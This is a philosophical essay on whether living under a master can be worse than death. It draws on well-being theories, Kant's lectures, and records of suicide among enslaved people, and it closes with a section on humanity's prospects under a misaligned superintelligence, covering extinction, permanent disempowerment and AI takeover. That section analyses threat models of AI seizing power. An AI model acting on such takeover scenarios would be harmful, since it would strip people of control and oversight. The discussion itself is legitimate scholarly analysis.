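Suppose the woman has forty years left, in which her pleasures are worth 40, her friendships 25 and her knowledge 15, for a total of 80. Freedom would add 20, so the same years without a master would be worth 100. Suppose too that she wants all these things for their own sake, so a desire theorist would also value what she has at 80. The numbers for what counts against her life are assumptions, chosen to be large enough to matter but not so large that they settle the question in advance.

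| Theory | What counts | Her remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasures only: 40 | 40 |
| Frustration view, if she mildly wishes to be free | 80 − 10 | 70 |
| Aversion view, if she mildly wishes to be free but does not mind her master | 80 − 0 | 80 |
| Aversion view, if she hates being ruled for its own sake | 80 − 30 | 50 |
| Objective list, with subjugation as a privation | 80 + 0 | 80 |
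| Objective list, with subjugation as bad as freedom is good | 80 − 20 | 60 |
| Freedom as a condition of every other good | 80 × 0 | 0 |
| Whole-life view, if she was once free | 80 − 50 for a spoiled story | 30 |
| Whole-life view, if she was born subjugated | 80 − 0 | 80 |

None of these totals is below zero. For the woman's life to be worse than death, the value of subjugation would have to be worse than −80, which is over four times as bad as her freedom would have been good. If merely being alive has some value of its own, which Woodard leaves open, subjugation would have to be even worse.

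If subjugation is exactly as bad as freedom is good, freedom must be worth more than 80 for subjugation to outweigh the other 80. Freedom would then be worth more than all of a free person's pleasures, friendships and knowledge together. Few people live as if they believed this, since free people often give up some independence for a marriage, a better-paid job or a place in a religious order.

A bad can also be greater than the corresponding good. Mathison reports that the philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks this about some beliefs. On his view, knowing the ordinary facts about one's own life is a small good at most, but being completely wrong about them, like someone in a machine that simulates a life, is a serious evil. Subjugation could be similar, in that free people may hardly notice their freedom while having a master could be very bad. This is probably the best way to defend a large robust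 bad, but it requires a reason to think that subjugation is like a life of delusion. The two differ in at least one way, since the woman in the test case knows who her master is and what he could do to her.

A much smaller bad could make life not worth living for someone whose life has less good in it. If a subjugated man's pleasures and friendships are worth only 15 and subjugation counts for −20, his remaining life is worth −5. A free man with the same pleasures and friendships would still have a life worth living. So a person could reasonably think that subjugation sometimes makes a life not worth living, without thinking that it does so for the woman in the test case.

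The number of years left also matters on some theories. The woman's goods over forty years come to 2 a year. If subjugation counts for −0.5 a year, every year is worth living, whether she has ten left or a hundred. A spoiled life story is more like a single loss that stays the same size however long she lives. If that loss is 50, she needs more than twenty-five years to make up for it, and with only ten left her remaining life would be worth −30. On these figures, a newly conquered old woman would have a reason to prefer death that her granddaughter would not. Velleman would distrust the calculation, since he denies that pleasant days can always make up for a bad turn in the story.

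## Whether choosing death serves a person's good or their honour

On most theories of well-being, a master's power alone would have to be extremely bad for the woman in the test case to make her better off dead. But many people who preferred death to slavery were not talking about well-being. Cicero said that Romans measure everything by dignity and virtue, Seneca complained of the caged Rhodian's shameful weakness, and Garnet called voluntary submission a sin. They may have meant that people should die rather than submit because submitting is shameful or wrong, even if life afterwards would be pleasant.

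If people choose death over subjugation for the sake of honour, adding up the goods and bads in a slave's life cannot refute them. A judge can turn down a bribe without claiming that the money would have made her miserable. Similarly, someone can refuse to live under a conqueror while admitting that they would probably have enjoyed that life.

### Kant on living honourably

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that people must sometimes give up their lives for honour, but also that suicide is always wrong. He discussed both in lectures on ethics, which survive in students' notes. Stellino (2020), in *Immanuel Kant. The Moral Duty of Self-Preservation*, dates these lectures to about 1775, before Kant worked out his mature moral theory.

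In the version in The Ethics of Suicide's *Immanuel Kant*, Kant says that people need not live, or live happily, but must live honourably as long as they live. He concludes that misery gives nobody a right to die, because otherwise anyone could take their own life for lack of pleasure. This argument is weak, because a rule could allow people to choose death to escape endless torture without allowing them to choose it to escape boredom.

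Stellino counts seven arguments against suicide in Kant's work. One is that people who kill themselves use their freedom to destroy it, which Kant thought contradictory. Another, from the *Groundwork* of 1785, is that someone who dies to escape a difficult situation treats himself as a mere means to a tolerable life. Kant also told his students that people belong to God, like bondmen in the care of a kind master, much as Josephus had told his companions in the cave. Stellino points out that this is hard to reconcile with Kant's claim in the same lectures that a person can never be property.

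Kant saw the appeal of Seneca's idea that nobody has power over a man who is ready to die. Kant said such a man can tell "the rudest truths to the cruellest of tyrants". But he thought the man would also be dangerous, because no punishment could restrain him from crime. Stellino replies that people who learn they have a terminal illness do not usually start committing crimes.

Kant would have agreed with the republicans that the woman in the test case is unfree. Kleingeld's *Me, My Will, and I* argues that Kant used the republican idea of freedom. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he equates freedom with independence from being compelled by another person's choice. By that definition, most women in his society were unfree too. He denied them full citizenship but did not suggest that they had a reason to die.

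One passage in the lectures comes closer to saying that subjection is worse than death. Kant says that a woman who can stay alive only by surrendering her person to another's will must give up her life, because she would otherwise be giving herself up "as a thing". He seems to have been thinking of sexual honour, but his reason could apply to any kind of surrender. It might rule out the bargain with a conqueror that Hobbes described. It would not apply to people born into slavery or enslaved by force, because they never gave themselves up.

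Kant also says in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that a man of honour would choose death over convict labour, while a scoundrel would choose the labour. His point is that the man of honour values honour more than life, and would choose death even if he could have borne the labour quite well. Kant does not say that the labour would make this man's life worse than death for him.

### Cato and the man at the gallows

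Kant found Cato's suicide the hardest to condemn. In Kant's account, all of Rome relied on Cato to resist Caesar. If Cato submitted, others would see no point in holding out, but his death might encourage them to fight on. Cato also thought that if he could not live as Cato, he could not live at all. Kant called Cato's suicide the only example that had given the world an opportunity to defend suicide.

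Stellino shows that the scholars who concluded that Kant made an exception for Cato overlooked a later passage in the same lecture. Kant says there that it would have been noble for Cato to endure any torture Caesar inflicted, but that killing himself was not noble. The scholar Yvonne Unna, whom Stellino quotes, explains that a person can sympathise with someone's wish for an honourable death without thinking that it justifies suicide.

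Caesar would probably have pardoned Cato, not tortured him. Being steadfast would then have meant going home and continuing to say that Caesar had no right to pardon anyone. If Kant is right, Cato should have tried this, even though it might have been harder to keep up than silence under torture and might have looked like surrender to other Romans.

Kant thought a chosen death was suicide only if the person intended to destroy himself. He called a soldier who dies defending his comrades a "victim of fate". In another of his examples, a ruler threatens to hang a man unless he gives false evidence against an innocent person. If the man refuses and the ruler hangs him, he has not killed himself. He would have been delighted if the ruler had backed down and let him live without lying, whereas someone who wanted to die would have seen survival as a failure.

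Locke's slave, who resists his master to bring on the death he wants, falls somewhere in between. The philosopher Héctor Wittwer reads Kant as saying that suicides must die by their own action, so Locke's slave would not count as a suicide. Stellino thinks it is enough that a person intends to die, even if someone else kills them. Stellino's view fits the lectures better, and it separates Locke's slave from Douglass, who was ready to die when he fought Covey but was trying to stop the whippings.

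The woman in the test case has no orders to refuse, so she could die only by killing herself or by provoking her master to kill her. Kant would forbid the first and, on Stellino's reading, the second.

Other philosophers have used Kant's ideas to reach less strict conclusions. Thomas Hill, for example, thinks that some suicides are justified and even commendable. Kant left five hard cases open in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. One was Frederick the Great of Prussia, who carried the means to kill himself when he went to war, presumably so that captors could not force him to agree to a ransom that would harm his country. But Unna found that Kant answered or suggested an answer to four of the five cases elsewhere, and rejected suicide each time.

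### Velleman on dignity

Velleman (1999) defends a Kantian view of suicide in *A Right of Self-Termination?*. He argues that dignity, but not benefit to oneself, can justify ending one's life. He agrees that others should generally defer to a person's judgement about whether her life is worth living, but he denies that she has a right to end it just because it is not worth living.

Velleman's argument starts from Stephen Darwall's proposal that what is good for a person is whatever it is rational to want for that person's sake. A woman's comfort, for instance, matters only because she matters. Velleman follows Kant in calling the value people have in themselves "dignity", and in thinking they have it because they are rational. He argues that what is good or bad for a person cannot outweigh the value of the person, just as a means cannot outweigh the end that makes it worth having. On his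 view, someone who dies to escape harm is treating herself as one more thing to trade. He thinks selling oneself into slavery is wrong for the same reason, even if the seller is right about the benefits.

This argument has a gap. If a woman's good matters because she matters, people who care about her should want her life to go well. If she has only torture ahead of her, they may want her life to end for her sake, without treating her as something to be traded. Velleman cannot reply that dignity requires keeping her in existence, because he says it requires only respect. So he has to show that dying to escape harm is disrespectful, and his comparison with means and ends does not show this.

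Velleman thinks that respect sometimes requires destruction. Honour guards destroy tattered flags, and people bury or burn corpses, so that these things do not become an affront to what they once were. He thinks death may likewise be justified when a person can no longer have both life and dignity. His example is a patient described by the philosopher Frances Kamm, whose whole life is focused on unbearable pain. Kamm thinks such a patient could decline "the honor of being a person". Velleman replies that dignity is not an honour that anyone can decline. He says that if the patient may die, it is because pain has left her unable to choose any goal except relief and has destroyed her as a rational agent beyond recovery.

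Subjugation rarely destroys a person's reason permanently. Even Covey did not do this to Douglass. A master who tortured someone without pause, or permanently destroyed her mind with drugs, could reduce her to the condition of Kamm's patient. The woman in the test case reads, argues with her friends and makes plans, so her reason is intact. Velleman's remark about selling oneself into slavery does not apply to her either, unless she sold herself.

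Velleman says that dignity has nothing to do with social status, so he could not treat what Patterson called social death as a loss of dignity. For the same reason, a captured flag is not a better comparison for a slave than a tattered one on his view. Soldiers who burned their own flags to keep them from the enemy did so to protect their regiment's reputation.

On Velleman's view, enslaved people therefore have fewer reasons to die than they would if their own good could justify death. Suppose a man enslaved in a mine has a remaining life worth −50 to him. If his own good can justify his death, he has a strong reason to die. On Velleman's view, the badness of his remaining life does not justify his death unless his suffering has also destroyed his ability to reason.

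### Whether the slave is disgraced

The main objection to dying for honour is that the disgrace of slavery belongs to the master. If a man kidnaps a woman and makes her work for him, only he has done something shameful. She has not lost her honour, so she cannot regain it by dying.

Kant's principles support this. He told his students that humanity deserves esteem even in a bad man. If even a murderer keeps his dignity, a slave must keep hers despite what others have done to her. But Kant did not apply this principle consistently. He doubted that a man could honour his own humanity if others dishonoured it. He also said that Lucretia, a Roman noblewoman who killed herself after a king's son raped her, should instead have fought to the death. This blames her for surviving the attack, when all the fault was her attacker's.

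The confusion arises partly because "honour" can mean either other people's respect or a person's own integrity. In Kant's German, the words for honour and honesty share a root, and according to Pinzani (2023), the idea that the two coincide runs through the *Metaphysics of Morals*. A master can make the neighbours despise a slave, but their contempt does not make her dishonest. If it hurts her, it makes her life worse, and she can weigh it against her friendships and pleasures.

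It would also be cruel to say that slavery disgraces the slave. Millions of people lived and died in slavery, and many of them raised children and looked after each other in terrible conditions. If submission were so shameful that people should die to avoid it, they would all have acted shamefully by staying alive.

### What a master can demand

However, some masters give the kind of shameful orders that worried the Stoics, such as to whip another slave. A slave who obeys under threat has a strong excuse, but she has still taken part in the harm. She can therefore have a reason of honour to refuse, even if she expects to be killed for it.

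Demands for self-abasement are harder to judge. Suppose a master orders a man to kneel and say he deserves to be a slave. Kant would probably tell him to refuse, because Kant thought it better to die honoured than to gain a few years by a disgraceful act. But nobody believes what a man says under threat, and these words injure no one else. If he says them so that he can go home to his children, he has arguably kept his integrity. It would be worse if the master wore him down until he meant them, because he would then have lost some self-respect. Even so, he could regain it as long as he could still think.

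These demands give a person reason to disobey, not to kill themselves. A promise extracted by torture hardly disgraces the person who makes it, so honour doesn't seem to require suicide even if captors can make refusal impossible, as Frederick may have feared. Protecting his country would have been a better reason for him to die, but that is a concern for other people rather than for his own honour.

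If her master demands nothing, the woman in the test case doesn't have to do anything shameful. Someone who distrusts kind rulers, as Addison's Cato did, might say that accepting his kindness makes her complicit, because a contented slave can make her master look good. But she can tell everyone that he has no right to his power over her. If he punishes her for saying so, he is demanding her silence, and she can refuse that demand. If he lets her say it, she can keep both her life and her honour.

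### When it is rational to die

A person who considers only her own good has no reason to choose certain death over a life worth living. If honour counts too, she can have a reason to die even though living would have been good for her. Velleman argues that "rational" should cover concern for both one's good and one's honour, because if it were rational to care only about one's own interests, nobody could rationally make a sacrifice for anyone else.

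A person's honour can give a reason only for her own choices. Margaret Garner and the fathers at Masada chose death for their children. A two-year-old like Garner's daughter cannot betray a friend or grovel to a master, so she has no honour to protect by dying. To argue that death was better for her, one has to show that her life would have been bad for her.

The man in Kant's example, by contrast, makes his own choice. Suppose he is happily married, likes his work, and would have a remaining life worth 80 to him if he gave the false evidence. He refuses, and so gives up all 80, because he thinks he should not send an innocent man to the gallows to save himself. He has not miscalculated, and he need not think that life under this ruler is worse than death. His wife may wish he had lied, and she may be right that they would have been happy, but that would not make his choice irrational.

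## What people who lost their freedom chose and said

Nobody can ask the imaginary woman in the test case whether her life is worth living, but enslaved people in the Americas faced something like her choice under much worse conditions. Some killed themselves, most stayed alive, and a few left accounts of why. Each death or account may be evidence about having a master in itself, or only about the cruelty that came with it.

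### What the records can show

Before the American Civil War, people on both sides of the dispute over slavery used suicide among slaves to argue about how bad slavery was. George Fitzhugh, a pro-slavery writer, claimed that no slaves killed themselves, because all of them were happy. William Wells Brown, who had escaped from slavery, told a London audience in 1850 that life without liberty "was of no value in the estimation of the slave", and cited slave suicides as proof. Both men were arguing for a side and had no figures on how many slaves killed themselves.

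Snyder (2015), in *The Power to Die*, searched for suicides by enslaved people in ship logs, surgeons' journals, legal records, newspapers and slave narratives. In an interview with The Junto (*Terri Snyder, The Power to Die*, 2015), she says the surviving documents undercount them. Most officials and owners had no duty to account for a slave's death. A suicide also damaged the owner's reputation, and one enslaved man reported that his master had warned him never to mention a suicide. Charles Ball, a former slave, wrote in his published life story that a "certain degree of disgrace" fell on the master.

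Owners were more willing to report suicides when they stood to gain. In colonial Virginia, they could petition the legislature for compensation when outlawed slaves died, and 26 of these petitions report a suicide. Another 15 concern fugitives who were found dead, with the cause unknown or unrecorded. The 26 slaves who reportedly killed themselves were accused of murder, arson, robbery and other crimes that carried the death penalty for slaves. Most were choosing between suicide and execution, so their choices are very weak evidence of whether they would have preferred death to continued slavery.

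Newspapers are no more reliable. Between November 1860 and December 1865, the *Richmond Daily Dispatch* printed 96 stories about suicide or attempted suicide, only five of them about Black people. Its editors may have heard of few cases or assumed that white readers would not care. Antislavery papers had the opposite bias. Richard Bell, another historian of suicide in early America, describes how reformers used these deaths to present slavery as a moral problem that demanded action. They may have favoured stories about bereaved mothers, which were likely to move Northern readers. Private papers might help correct both biases, but an essay in the history journal *Commonplace* describes how frustrating it is to search unindexed diaries and letters for mentions of suicide.

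David Lester, a psychologist who studies suicide, tried to estimate the suicide rate among slaves but had difficulty finding unambiguous data on how they had died, according to the National Humanities Center's *Suicide among Slaves*. He also observed that African Americans today kill themselves less often than white Americans do, and suggested that this may reflect an African outlook that accepts suicide "only as a very last resort". *African American suffering and suicide under slavery*, a 2006 master's thesis, finds that the rates among slaves appear "surprisingly low" and offers a similar explanation.

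If culture kept the suicide rate low, the rate is poor evidence that enslaved people thought their lives worth living, just as religious scruples weakened Locke's test. The cultural explanation is also rather crude, because Snyder says that the Igbo of West Africa regarded suicide as a grave offence, much as Europeans did, but found it more acceptable as the slave trade grew.

A commission in Cuba investigated reports that 1,337 slaves had killed themselves between 1839 and 1845, or about 190 a year. Cuba had roughly 400,000 enslaved people at the time, so the reported rate was about 48 per 100,000 a year. That is several times the rate in most countries today, but it also means that in any one year more than 99.9% of enslaved people in Cuba did not kill themselves.

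As many as one in five Africans killed themselves within a year of reaching Cuba, according to a far higher mid-century estimate. If only 5,000 Africans landed each year, a fifth would be 1,000 deaths, over five times the annual number the commission looked into for the whole enslaved population. Either officials missed most of the deaths or the estimate was badly wrong.

Snyder thinks suicide was more common in the West Indies than on the North American mainland, perhaps because so many people in the sugar colonies died of other causes soon after they arrived. But she points out that British parliamentary investigators questioned witnesses about suicide in the West Indies, and no similar testimony exists for North America. Some of the apparent difference may therefore come from this gap in the records.

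### Captives who could not choose

Even a complete count of suicides would leave out people who wanted to die but could not. Snyder told The Junto that crews on slave ships put up nets to keep captives on board and force-fed those who refused to eat. A man who reached Barbados alive because sailors had force-fed him had not chosen slavery over death, so Locke's inference from staying alive fails for him and for anyone else whose captors made suicide impossible.

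Captors also made suicide difficult on land and on rivers. William Wells Brown, in a passage reprinted by the National Humanities Center, describes a Mississippi steamboat that carried slaves in a large room on the lower deck, chained in pairs and strictly watched. Brown writes that one woman, whom traders had taken from her husband and children, was not chained and killed herself on the journey. Some of the chained people may have wanted to do the same, but they appear in the records as survivors.

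Some captains and owners mutilated the bodies of people who had killed themselves, and told the other captives that the dead could now never rejoin their ancestors. Snyder found no evidence that the people forced to watch believed this, but the threat shows that the captors thought captives were killing themselves in the hope of rejoining their ancestors. Charles Ball wrote that the Africans he knew in slavery expected to return after death to their own country and their former companions.

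As with Garnet's warning about heaven, death does not have a value of zero for a person who believes it will return her home. If the rest of her life in slavery is worth 20 to her and a return home would be worth 100, she has a good reason to die even though her life is worth living. Her choice shows only that she would rather be at home than enslaved.

### What happened before the deaths

Few enslaved people could write, so almost none of those who killed themselves left an explanation. Relatives, neighbours, masters and abolitionists gave reasons afterwards, most often punishment. Elizabeth Keckley, later Mary Todd Lincoln's dressmaker, had an uncle who killed himself after losing his master's plough lines for the second time, because the master had promised to whip him. An enslaved woman in Baltimore begged her rescuers to let her die, saying she would "sooner be dead than go back again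 to be beaten". Former slaves told similar stories about aunts and neighbours in interviews in the 1930s. These accounts are strong evidence that violence and the fear of it could make life unbearable, but they provide little evidence about life under a master who never whipped anyone.

Witnesses also often mentioned sale and separation. William Grimes, a former slave, thought that perhaps nothing in slavery was more painful than the parting of parents and children. Charles Ball considered suicide when a trader took him from his family in Maryland to South Carolina. The master's power directly caused this harm, since he could break up a family only because he owned its members, but the harm came from his using that power, not merely from having it.

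The thesis on suffering and suicide under slavery found that enslaved people often killed themselves after their situation worsened or a hope was disappointed. They had already been slaves, many of them all their lives, so if having a master was enough to make their lives worse than death, they would have had the same reason to die the year before. Something else, such as a sale or a beating, seems to have prompted the suicides.

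However, subjugation could still have been part of the reason. Suppose an enslaved man's life is worth 10 to him and would be worth 30 if he were free, and that a life below zero is worse than death. If losing his wife takes away 25, he is left at −15, while a free man would be left at 5. The loss came last, but it pushed him below zero only because subjugation had already taken away 20. So the timing suggests that subjugation alone was rarely enough, but it doesn't show how much subjugation contributed.

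Recaptured runaways are better evidence about the loss of freedom. Several killed themselves rather than go back, including a man whom Austin Steward, a former slave, saw on a boat leaving Albany with his captors. But Steward says this man had fled a cruel master in Maryland, and runaways could expect to be whipped when they returned. As with the Virginian outlaws, it is hard to know how much they were trying to avoid slavery itself and how much the punishment.

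The owners of George, a skilled mechanic in Georgia, freed him in their will, but their heirs overturned it and put him on a steamboat to a new home as a slave. He killed himself on the way. The story does not mention any cruelty by his old owners. He had lost his freedom, but he was also leaving a place he knew for an unknown master. *The Mystery*, an African American newspaper, printed the story as an anecdote it had heard from a visitor and concluded that George had preferred "Death before slavery". This was the newspaper's interpretation, since it reported nothing George had said about his reasons.

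Sampson Richardson, a slave in Louisiana, had saved $1,200 to buy his freedom. He gave the money to someone for safekeeping, and killed himself after that person said it was lost. He had lost his hope of release, though his enslavement was otherwise no worse than before. Douglass said that such hope had kept Douglass himself alive. A witness thought the loss had driven Richardson insane, so he may not have been weighing one life against another.

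Many historians have described suicide by enslaved people as resistance, because it deprived the owner of a worker and defied his authority. Snyder agrees that these deaths showed that owners did not have complete control, whatever the people who died had intended. But she warns against assuming that resistance was their main purpose, because this can hide how much they were suffering. Their motive matters for comparing slavery with death, because someone who dies to harm his master may think his own life is still worth something, while someone who dies to end his pain probably does not.

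### Fountain Hughes and Solomon Northup

Face2Face Africa quotes Fountain Hughes, who was seventeen when slavery ended, as saying that he would end his life at once if he thought he would ever be a slave again, "Because you're nothing but a dog." The quote comes from an interview that Hermond Norwood of the Library of Congress recorded in Baltimore on 11 June 1949, when Hughes was 101. Encyclopedia Virginia's *An interview with Fountain Hughes* (1949) describes it as one of the few surviving recordings of a formerly enslaved person.

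This reason concerns status more than pain. A dog may have a kind owner and plenty to eat, but its owner can still do what he likes with it. Poverty does not seem to explain the remark either, since the Hughes family's material conditions were not much better in freedom than in slavery, according to History Matters' *We Was Jus’ Turned Out Like a Lot of Cattle*. Hughes still said he would sooner die than give up his freedom. He comes closer than most people who testified to saying that unfreedom is itself worse than death.

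They still fall short of it in some ways. People mistreat dogs as well as own them, and Hughes may have been thinking of the mistreatment. He was also talking about becoming a slave again at 101, after more than eighty years of freedom. That would have been a terrible end to his life, but a man who had never been free would not have faced the same loss. Hughes did not say that his first seventeen years had been worse than death, or that his parents would have been better off dead. And like the people who answered the Cold War polls, he knew that nobody would hold him to his answer.

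Solomon Northup, by contrast, found that he still valued his life in slavery. He was a free man in New York until kidnappers sold him in 1841, and he spent twelve years as a slave in Louisiana. In his autobiography, which the National Humanities Center quotes, he admits that he often found it pleasant to think of death as an end to his sorrow. But these thoughts vanished in moments of danger. While fighting for his life against a white overseer, he found that life was dear to him, "enslaved and treated as I was".

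Northup had lived as an adult both free and enslaved, so he was well placed to compare the two. But he explains his attachment to life by saying, much as Josephus did, that life is dear to every living thing, even a worm. An instinct like that does not show that he judged his life worth living. Death seemed welcome to him in calmer moments, when he was not in danger. He also hoped to see his wife and children in New York again, so his life in Louisiana was worth keeping partly for what might come after it.

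Northup's portrait of Patsey, a young woman enslaved on the same plantation, distinguishes the harm of being unfree from the harm of cruelty more clearly than his remarks about himself do. He remembered her as a cheerful girl, "rejoicing in the mere sense of existence". Their master abused her sexually, his jealous wife attacked her, and after an especially savage whipping she became silent and depressed and had nightmares. Patsey was enslaved throughout, so her legal status cannot explain the change. Northup could see only her outward behavior, and she may have been unhappy even when she seemed cheerful. But if he was right about her, she could enjoy being alive while enslaved, and violence ended that enjoyment.

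In August 1850, a convention at Cazenovia, New York, addressed a letter to enslaved people in the name of those who had escaped. The letter said that many thousands of the enslaved had killed themselves, called this a crime, and urged the rest to live because they might escape, they should serve God, and their deliverance was near. It did not say that life in slavery was good. Those at the convention could therefore have agreed with Hughes about what slavery was like and still given the opposite advice, because they expected slavery to end, while he was imagining that it had come back.

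### Mill on imprisonment for life

A life sentence can take away far more choices than some slaves lost, and it can last just as long. In 1868 the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of the British parliament, argued for keeping the death penalty for the worst murders because he thought the alternative, hard labour for life, was crueller (McCabe, *What is Odious in Death is not Death Itself*). He compared "the short pang of rapid death" with shutting a man up in "a living tomb" to do hard and monotonous work with no pleasant sights or sounds and no earthly hope.

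Mill mostly describes suffering or the lack of something good, and he does not count being in another person's power as a separate evil. By his principles, a prisoner with books, visitors and interesting work might have a life well worth living, even though he still could not leave. In a well-run country, the prisoner may not be fully subjugated, because courts and inspectors can check what his guards do to him. The woman in the test case can go for a walk, but she has nobody to complain to.

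Mill thought people preferred life sentences to the death penalty because they failed to imagine either one properly. They feared death far more than they should because they pictured it as if they would still be alive to experience being dead, and they didn't picture decades of prison in any detail. McCabe points out that this creates a problem for Mill's argument that the death penalty would deter murderers by terrifying the public. Jurors come from that public, and they would send a man to his death only if they had lost some of that terror.

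Mill may have been right that jurors misjudged both punishments, but he had never served a life sentence, so his description of it as a "living tomb" was also a guess. He was deciding what would be kinder to prisoners without giving them a choice. Offering them that choice would test his claim, though their answers would depend on the prison and on whether they believed they would never leave it.

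### A forecast about conquest

People who expect to be conquered sometimes say they would rather die. In the fall of 1864, as the Union army approached, Grace Brown Elmore, a white woman in South Carolina, wrote in her diary about the prospect of living under Northern rule. She asked God to grant her "death sooner than a life amongst the abominations" of the Yankees. Elmore did not take her own life, and the Confederacy lost the war a few months later.

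Her prayer expresses a dread of being ruled by people she hated, but she was also afraid of what soldiers might do to her. Another woman, Eliza Busey, a mother of eight in Georgia, tried to kill herself after the army had passed through her neighbourhood. The asylum that admitted her blamed the sudden death of her husband, the loss of her property and the distress of the invasion. She had also given birth less than a year before. These causes are distinct from Northern rule itself, and any of them could have harmed a woman whose own side was winning.

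Elmore's forecast is useful mainly as a warning against trusting such predictions. She had never lived the life she was rejecting, and what she had heard about it came from frightened neighbours and wartime rumour. The conquerors she feared were also about to free millions of enslaved people, who had been much less free under white Southerners than she would be under the North.

### Whose judgement should count

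Free people's forecasts of unfree life can be too gloomy or too rosy, and they often serve the forecaster's interests. Mill and Elmore expected the worst of lives they had never led, while slaveholders and their doctors made the opposite mistake about slaves. John Galt, who ran a lunatic asylum in Virginia, wrote that slaves saw a future with "no cloud on its horizon" because they owned nothing they could lose. Others added that masters fed and housed slaves and cared for them when they were ill.

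Galt and his colleagues also wrote as if slavery were only a form of dependence, which confuses dependence with subjugation. A man who cannot get out of bed may need a nurse at every hour and still be able to dismiss her, or complain to someone who can. The woman in the test case needs no help from her master and cannot get rid of him. Many people fear becoming helpless, and many helpless people are glad to be alive, but neither fact settles what life is worth under a power that one cannot check.

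A person living under subjugation usually knows better than an outsider what that life contains. An enslaved woman knew whether she had friends, how often she was afraid, and whether she woke up wishing that she had not. A free man could only guess, and he was likely to think of her chains and overlook her friends. But she might not have dared to complain while her master could hear of it, or she might have got used to conditions that nobody should accept. Former slaves could speak more freely after emancipation, but their interviewers' interests and expectations shaped the conversations, as Encyclopedia Virginia points out. Many of those interviewed were also recalling events from seventy or eighty years before.

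A survey of survivors also leaves out the dead. Suppose that 100 surviving captives say their lives are worth 10 on average, and that 5 others, whose lives were worth −40, have killed themselves. The average for all 105 is then about 7.6, still well above zero. It would take 25 such deaths, or a fifth of the whole group, to bring the average down to zero. The highest estimate of the share of new arrivals in Cuba who killed themselves is also a fifth, so if that estimate is right, correcting for suicides could change the conclusion for them. The correction would probably be much smaller for most enslaved people. On a ship where the crew prevented every suicide, no correction would be needed, because even the people who most wanted to die would still be there to answer.

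Even if most captives under a certain master find their lives worth living, a few may be right that theirs are not. Patsey might have given different answers before and after the whippings, and both could have been correct. This is a reason to trust a person's report about her own life more than anyone else's, and to be careful about applying it to other people. Hughes's remark is not evidence that slavery was worse than death for another man, and Northup's love of life could not have obliged Hughes to go back.

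Someone who has to decide before he is captured can only predict what his life would be like. He would do well to start with what people who have lived under that kind of master say about it, then adjust for what he knows is different about himself, such as poor health or a long life of freedom. If he finds that most of them had lives worth living, his dread is probably exaggerated. Their reports will not change his mind if, like Addison's Cato, he objects to being ruled at all.

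## Surviving under a misaligned superintelligence

Nobody has lived under a superintelligence, so nobody can correct a frightened person's forecast from experience. Writers on AI have to infer how it would treat people under its rule, and they disagree about whether anyone would survive.

### What might happen to people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the race to build smarter-than-human AI, expect such an AI to kill everyone. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call this "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival, because the AI would use up the Earth's resources for its own purposes. They compare building it to drinking poison, which would be a mistake even if a brilliant doctor might save you with a miracle cure that "merely leaves you paralyzed from the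 neck down".

A man who takes poison and is left paralysed is far worse off than if he had never taken it, but he may still be glad that a doctor saved his life. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore be right that the chance of survival is no reason to build a superintelligence, even if the survivors would have lives worth living.

The online post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful about survival. It predicts that people will probably live on in comfort but never regain power. Keeping humanity alive would use almost none of a superintelligence's resources, so even slight concern for people might be enough, and an AI could pick up that much concern from the human writing it learned from. The post suggests that humans who discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses would not let it die out if they could save it easily and safely. On this view, the lasting harm is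 a cap on resources. Humanity would get a tiny share of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach, and no human could ever grow into a mind that rivals the ruling AIs.

A commenter on the post replied with an analogy from Yudkowsky. An AI that enclosed the sun to collect its energy could spare enough light for the Earth as easily as a billionaire could spare a few dollars, but billionaires don't give strangers a few dollars just because they can afford to. The post's author answered that philanthropy is common enough to weaken the analogy, and that humanity is much harder to overlook than one stranger. Much depends on what kind of concern the AI has. Even a billionth of its resources would be plenty if it set aside a fixed share for people, but if it puts every resource to the use it likes best, people could come a close second every time and get nothing.

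Humanity's survival is also different from the survival of the people now alive. In the same discussion, the post's author says that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and later restart the species from genetic data and the contents of the internet. A commenter on another post, *Levels of Doom*, recalls a poll about the reverse case, in which everyone now alive lives happily and dies of old age but no more babies are born. Grotius and Russell defended submission partly because a people can outlive those who surrender. That reason would support the restart, even though it saves nobody now alive, but not the happy last generation.

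*Levels of Doom* also points out that people understand "disempowerment" in opposite ways, some as a step towards extinction and others as a pleasant condition to live in. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, offers more exact terms. AI systems dominate people by having illegitimate power over them, incapacitate people by taking away the means to build a good life, and disenfranchise humanity by making the decisions that shape civilisation. People who lost power permanently but lived comfortably would be dominated and disenfranchised but not incapacitated, while people kept as if in a badly run zoo would suffer all three. Bales mostly leaves open how bad each would be, and considers the case for expecting AI to gain so much power speculative.

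*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) ranks the outcomes using scenarios from the physicist Max Tegmark. Van Belle rates life under a benevolent dictator "good", life under a zookeeper who keeps some people alive "very bad", and the death of everyone "horrible". He evidently thinks even the zoo is better than extinction, though he does not argue for the order.

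### Whether a kind superintelligence would still be a master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that once computers took control, people would survive only if the computers allowed it, and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that even if we were lucky enough to be kept as pets, we would be slaves. He is writing about friendly AI, which cares about human interests, but if his argument works for a friendly superintelligence, it works even more easily for a misaligned one.

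Sparrow uses Pettit's account of domination as an unchecked power to interfere. He argues that a superintelligence would dominate people even if it acted only in their interests and consulted them first. In his view, a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens who reject its reasons can stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, because it could outwit every attempt. Even if it were certain never to want to harm people, they would still be at its mercy, since "if it wanted to 'eat' us, it could". To leave people free, it would have to be unable to act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build one like that. He also expects people to start pandering to the AI, as cats and dogs please their owners to get fed.

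He concludes that superintelligence would be disastrous for humanity because it would end human freedom, and that people should reconsider whether to research AI at all. But he compares life under a superintelligence with life without one, and never ranks it below death. He allows that people might in some circumstances be right to agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they see the prospect as a "threat rather than promise". That would be hard to explain if he thought a pet's life was worse than death for the pet, unless people agreed to it to prevent something worse or for someone else's sake.

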